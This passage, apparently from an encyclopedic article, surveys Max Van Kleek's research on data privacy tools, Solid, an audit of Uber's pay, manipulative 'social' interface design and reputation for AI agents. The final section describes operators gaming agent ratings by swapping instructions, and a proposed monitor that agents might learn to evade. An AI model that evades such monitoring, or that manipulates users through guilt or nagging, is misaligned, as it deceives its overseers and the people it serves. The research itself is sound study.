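The screen normally covered the past 24 hours. A householder could see, for instance, that the television had communicated with an advertising company overnight, but not what it had sent, because IoT Refine did not read the contents and many devices encrypted them. An internet address may also belong to a company that rents out servers rather than the one that uses the data. IoT Refine kept its records indefinitely, which created a detailed new history of the household's activity.

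Van Kleek and colleagues tested the prototype informally with other researchers and installed it in a demonstration house in Watford. They reported that people found the information interesting and felt poorly informed about their devices. The team had not yet tried the prototype in anyone's home.

### End user empowerment and its limits

In a short, undated University of Oxford interview, Van Kleek called the aim of his work "end user empowerment". He wanted to find out which tools would help people survive, and even thrive, among devices that collect data about them and algorithms that shape their daily lives. He wanted software to help people work out their own preferences rather than replace their judgement. He argued that AI had clearly helped "the most privileged players", including Google and Facebook, but had helped ordinary users much less. He expected the next generation of AI to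 do more for them. He offered no evidence for the comparison or the forecast.

As part of the same effort, Van Kleek explained technology to the public. On 21 May 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, he published *C19 Digital Contact Tracing* (2020) on his research group's website. It introduced readers to apps that use phones to record whom people have recently been near. He noted that these apps track phones as a substitute for tracking people, which relies on most people carrying a smartphone.

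But knowing more helps people only if they can act on it, and often they have no real alternative. The 2017 experiment always offered an equally good app, but outside the laboratory, someone may need the app that their bank or their friends use. The Android survey suggests that switching would often achieve little, since nine in ten apps contained tracker addresses. No major phone system then let users block trackers inside apps. Even in the experiment, some people sounded defeated, and one was "just resigned to Google".

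*Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home* (Seymour, Kraemer and colleagues, 2020), which Van Kleek co-wrote, provides the best test of the objection. The team put a system called Aretha in three homes for six weeks. For the first two weeks it only displayed the household's data flows, much as IoT Refine did. It then added short lessons on privacy and, for the last two weeks, a simple way to stop any device from contacting any company.

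The households learned a good deal about their devices but blocked very little. Aretha had recorded 428 destinations, most of them belonging to companies the participants did not know, and judging each one was too much work. Participants also feared breaking something. One father blocked a company and found that comments had disappeared from YouTube videos. With five children at home, he was wary of causing a problem he might not have time to fix.

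Two of the three households found other ways to act. One man began to use what he learned about companies when deciding where to shop. A woman started to notice the cookie and permission requests she used to ignore, and her family agreed that their daughter would stop sharing accounts with friends. The woman felt more in control by the end, but the father did not.

The objection is therefore largely right about devices and apps that people feel they cannot do without. A block button was a poor alternative when using it might break the product. Information did lead these households to change some habits, but they were habits that could be changed easily. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the researchers had chosen three households that were already interested in the subject. They also acknowledged that showing people a problem they cannot fix might make them feel more helpless.

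Information could still help people indirectly. In 2017, Van Kleek and his colleagues hoped that better-informed customers would push developers to use fewer trackers. Regulators could also use surveys like the Android one without users having to do anything. The team tested neither route in these studies. For smart homes, Seymour and colleagues suggested that experts prepare lists of companies to block, which households could switch on and adjust. In *Informing The Future of Data Protection in Smart Homes* (2019), Kraemer, Seymour, Binns, Van Kleek and Ivan Flechais also planned to take alternative designs to product teams and compliance officers at smart home companies, who can change what a device collects before anyone buys it.

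## The EWADA programme and recent work on AI, 2020 to 2026

The tools that Van Kleek and his colleagues built for phones and homes showed people where their data was going, but companies still received it. From 2020 he also worked on a more ambitious approach, in which people would keep their data and applications would have to request it. WebBox had the same aim, and the new project reunited him with one of the WebBox co-authors, Tim Berners-Lee. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, funded the project as the programme on Ethical Web and Data Architectures (EWADA).

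### Van Kleek's role in EWADA

Sources differ on whether Van Kleek was one of EWADA's leaders. On 2 September 2020, Jun Zhao announced a multi-million grant and named five academics as its leaders: Nigel Shadbolt, Berners-Lee, Van Kleek, Reuben Binns and Zhao. The programme began in June 2021 with a three-year term. By then Zhao (2021), in *EWADA/OMS Visiting Fellowship*, had named only Shadbolt and Berners-Lee as the programme's leaders, and the EWADA website does the same. The website's staff list, *Project Team Members*, includes Van Kleek under his university title, with no separate role.

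The Oxford Martin School's *Giving people control of their online data* sets out four themes:

- **Data autonomy** is a person's ability to control, manage and use data about themselves for their own ends.
- **Data privacy** covers ways to train AI on data that stays where it is, instead of moving to a large data centre.
- **Algorithmic accountability** covers ways to check whether automated decisions are fair and lawful, and to explain them.
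- **Data sharing** concerns legal bodies, such as trusts and cooperatives, that could hold data for a group of people.

Two of these themes build on Van Kleek's earlier research. EWADA's *Project publications* lists IoT Refine and the survey of Android trackers as background to the first theme, and the 2018 study of explanations to the third.

EWADA's original term ended in mid-2024, but the team carried on, and the programme's website was still reporting its events and papers in 2026. According to Zhao's *Design issues in the new year* (2025), the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes trustworthy data sharing, took over stewardship of Solid, the programme's main technology, in October 2024. Jesse Wright, an EWADA doctoral student, became the institute's Solid lead. Shadbolt and Zhao also won public funding for a two-year project on children's agency in the age of AI.

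### Solid and SolidGram

Solid is a web standard that lets people keep their data in stores called pods and decide which applications may use it. Berners-Lee leads its development. On an ordinary social network, one company stores the posts, runs the application and chooses what each person sees. Solid separates storage from the other two functions.

SolidGram, a prototype resembling Instagram, shows what this changes. It came out of an undergraduate's final-year project, which the EWADA team supervised in 2023–24. It works as follows:

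1. The user's posts stay in their own pod, along with details such as their age, interests and browsing history.
2. The user decides which of these details SolidGram may use to make recommendations.
3. The user picks a method of recommendation, based for example on their interests, their location or the posts they have liked.
4. SolidGram applies that method to the permitted data and shows the resulting feed.

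Someone who disliked the feed could change the method or withdraw their browsing history without deleting anything. As with WebBox, other applications could use the same posts if the owner agreed.

Zhao reports that people who tried SolidGram, and a fitness application built by another student, liked having this control, but does not say how many took part. People who like having control in a trial also may not use it every day. The households that tested Aretha had a button to block any company and hardly used it.

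The team recognised the problem. In a 2024 review, Zhao wrote that users, including children, generally welcomed control over their data but still needed help to exercise it. She listed several open challenges: scale, the barriers that keep people from choosing ethical alternatives, and the trade-off between ethical computing and usefulness. Generative AI had raised new questions about consent. Berners-Lee expects Solid to become more valuable as more applications join, much as a telephone network does with more subscribers. By the same reasoning, a system with few applications gives people little reason to leave the networks their friends already use.

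### Workers, volunteers and children

Moving data out of a company's control also means that someone else must make the rules for it. The doctoral student Jake Stein wrote *"You are you and the app. There's nobody else."* (2023) with Van Kleek and eight others. It is one of the papers selected in the University of Oxford's *The Ethical Web and Data Architecture in the Age of AI*. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain the data that platforms hold about them. Together they explored how these workers could set up their own data institutions, which manage data on behalf of a group, and what rules and technology these would need.

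The social network Mastodon already runs without a central company, on many separate servers that each have their own administrator. For *Trouble in Paradise?* (2024), Zhilin Zhang, Van Kleek and nine colleagues carried out a survey and then interviewed 16 administrators, some of whom hosted marginalised or stigmatised communities. They found that such servers could serve these communities' needs for safety, privacy and control over identity, but that the administrators had considerable trouble moderating content and building and governing a community. Decentralisation had passed them this work, which a company would otherwise do. The interviews give only the administrators' side, and members might judge their own safety differently.

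Van Kleek also co-wrote several papers on children. In *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (2024), Ge Wang, Van Kleek and their colleagues called for more careful thought about how to apply ethical principles when developing and governing AI for children, according to the Oxford Martin School. In a 2023 paper with Anirudh Ekambaranathan and Zhao, he used a design exercise to find out what developers need to make children's apps that respect privacy.

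The research on app tracking continued, now led by Konrad Kollnig. Van Kleek co-wrote *Before and after GDPR*, which compared tracking in mobile apps before and after the European law took effect. In 2021 he, Kollnig and Siddhartha Datta also published *I Want My App That Way*, about giving people back control of their devices.

### Auditing Uber's pay

Oxford's list of Van Kleek's publications stops at 2024, but at least three more of his papers appeared at conferences in 2025 and 2026. One continued the work with Worker Info Exchange.

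Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the country. Under dynamic pricing, Uber set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, using factors it did not fully disclose. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking.

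In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used data protection law to obtain drivers' data from Uber. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, 258 drivers requested theirs and gave it to the researchers. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Outside auditors usually have to infer how an algorithm works from what they can observe, whereas these files came from Uber's own systems. Fifteen drivers also discussed early charts at a session and helped choose what the researchers should measure.

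One of their concerns was how to count working time. Uber counts only the time a driver spends travelling to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. From 2020 to 2024, average pay was £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition but £15.98 on the tribunal's, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

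| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay on the tribunal's definition, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay on Uber's definition, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare (mean) | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

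Uber had said that its share remained stable on average, and the mean supports that. But Uber now took a larger share of expensive fares, sometimes more than half, and lost money on some other trips. It could therefore keep 38% more per hour without changing its average percentage. Dynamic pricing does not account for all of that increase, because the earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, and Uber's commission was still 20% for the first of those years.

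Drivers also spent longer waiting for their next job, and in most months from 2023 they spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year on each side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The paper describes this group's fall in pay as larger than the fall across all drivers, but by its own figures it was smaller, at about 8% (from £18.52 to £17.07) compared with 14%. Perhaps only the 14% figure allows for inflation.

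The researchers then tested whether a driver's experience was still a good guide to pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance and time of day, and used it to predict pay in a later year. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and a score below 0 was worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues concluded that what drivers had learned might no longer help them. They added that drivers could eventually learn the new patterns, since a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024.

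Their full results are harder to interpret. Models trained on any year from 2018 to 2022 failed for 2023, but one trained on 2017 scored 0.79. For 2024, a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. The scores vary so widely that the method may have been unstable.

The evidence on pay is stronger, although Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. The drivers who asked Worker Info Exchange for help may also have been unhappier than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The finding about Uber's share of each fare is less affected by these problems, because it follows directly from the new way of setting prices.

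### Interfaces that act socially

Van Kleek's 2018 work on explanations concerned what software should tell people about a decision. In *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek examined how software treats people when it addresses them as if it were a person, from chatbots to self-checkout machines and phone notifications.

Experiments since the 1990s had found that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even when they know that computers are not people. Much research treated this as an advantage, because a friendly interface can be more engaging and win more trust. Alberts and colleagues argued that it also creates new problems. For example, a notification that reads "I miss you" can prompt users to respond as they would to a friend, and a designer can exploit that response.

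They distinguished two kinds of bad design. A social dark pattern leads people to treat an interface as something with feelings, to steer them in ways or towards ends that they do not know about or have not agreed to. A social anti-pattern is a mistake by a designer who meant to be friendly or helpful but did not foresee how the message would come across.

In August 2022, Van Kleek and his colleagues surveyed 80 adult smartphone users, most of them in the UK, Canada and Ireland, about times when they had disliked how a machine spoke to them. Eleven respondents then turned on their app notifications for a week and noted any wording that bothered them. They also gave interviews and were invited to workshops on how systems such as a chatbot therapist or a robot carer should treat people.

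The answers revealed four manipulative tactics:

- **Playing on emotions**, for example by making the user feel guilty.
- **Being pushy**, by nagging or giving orders.
- **Mothering**, by behaving like a worried parent.
- **Being passive-aggressive**, by hinting at disappointment or disapproval.

The anti-patterns depended more on the situation. A message could embarrass someone in public, or a recommendation could seem to mock an insecurity. People disliked expressions of personal concern that had obviously been sent to everyone, and chatty language from a system that shouldn't have been acting as a friend.

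The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Alberts and colleagues define dark patterns without reference to the designer's intention, so a well-meant reminder to eat healthily may count as one if it works by shaming people. They mainly studied why people had bad experiences, and did not try to measure how common these were. They collected their examples a few months before the release of ChatGPT, mostly from short scripted messages. They expected the risks to be greater with systems that seem more human or that a user has come to trust over time. That is a reasonable prediction about today's chatbots, but the study could not test it.

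Van Kleek later worked on NurtureBot, a wellbeing chatbot for new parents described in *The Interaction Layer* (Viswanathan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024). One in three parents never seeks support, and the team thought an AI system could offer it cheaply and without stigma. People often abandon such systems because they find them unreliable or hard to understand, so the team explored whether designing one with parents would help. The study involved 32 parents, and the paper appeared at a major HCI conference in 2025.

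### Reputation for AI agents

Van Kleek's 2026 paper is about AI systems that act for people. Botao Amber Hu, who began a doctorate under his supervision in 2025, wrote it with him and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai. Of Van Kleek's work, it comes closest to addressing the risks of frontier AI, on which he does not appear to have published a general view.

A language model agent is a program that uses a model such as Claude or GPT to carry out tasks like booking travel or negotiating a contract. As agents begin to deal with one another, people will have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar one. Several groups have proposed giving agents verified identities and ratings, like sellers on eBay. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that this will not work.

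People with bad ratings lose business, which gives them a reason to behave better and warns others. Hu and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary theory that gives a condition for cooperation based on reputation to last, *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing another person's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping them and *b* is the benefit they receive. If helping costs 1 and gives the other person a benefit of 4, people must know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. The rating must also belong to someone who remains the same person, remembers the penalty, cares about it and cannot easily start again under a new name.

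Hu and colleagues argue that agents fail on all these points. An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. A new prompt can give the same model a different character. The model does not learn permanently from use, so a penalty has no lasting effect on it. Anyone can copy or replace an agent at almost no cost.

A dishonest operator could exploit this by having an agent complete thousands of small jobs honestly within hours. Once the agent's rating was high, the operator could change its instructions and accept one large payment. The customer would see an excellent score that the agent had earned under its old instructions. Hu and colleagues compare the problem to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several identities, because courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases. They say the comparison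 concerns the legal problem, not the suffering of people with the disorder.

"Agents should not be trusted—they should be watched," they write. They propose three controls that would apply before or during an agent's work:

1. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change triggered a new evaluation and reset its reputation.
2. A monitor would compare the agent's actions with what its operator had declared it would do.
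3. The system would automatically restrict or stop an agent that departed from this.

They admit the plan is unfinished. For instance, nobody has settled how large a change must be to trigger a new evaluation, and agents may learn to evade the monitor.

One objection is that ratings could discipline the company behind an agent even if they don't affect the agent. Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this to become less common as agents delegate work to other agents, and point to some agents that already run on blockchains and control their own money. Their argument depends heavily on this forecast, but they do not show how quickly such agents are spreading.

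The first control the paper recommends also weakens its claim that reputation cannot apply to agents. If changing an agent's configuration resets its reputation, customers could still learn something from the rating of an agent that has not changed. The paper therefore makes a convincing case against ratings attached only to a name, but a weaker one against reputation as such. It includes no experiment comparing ratings with the recommended controls.
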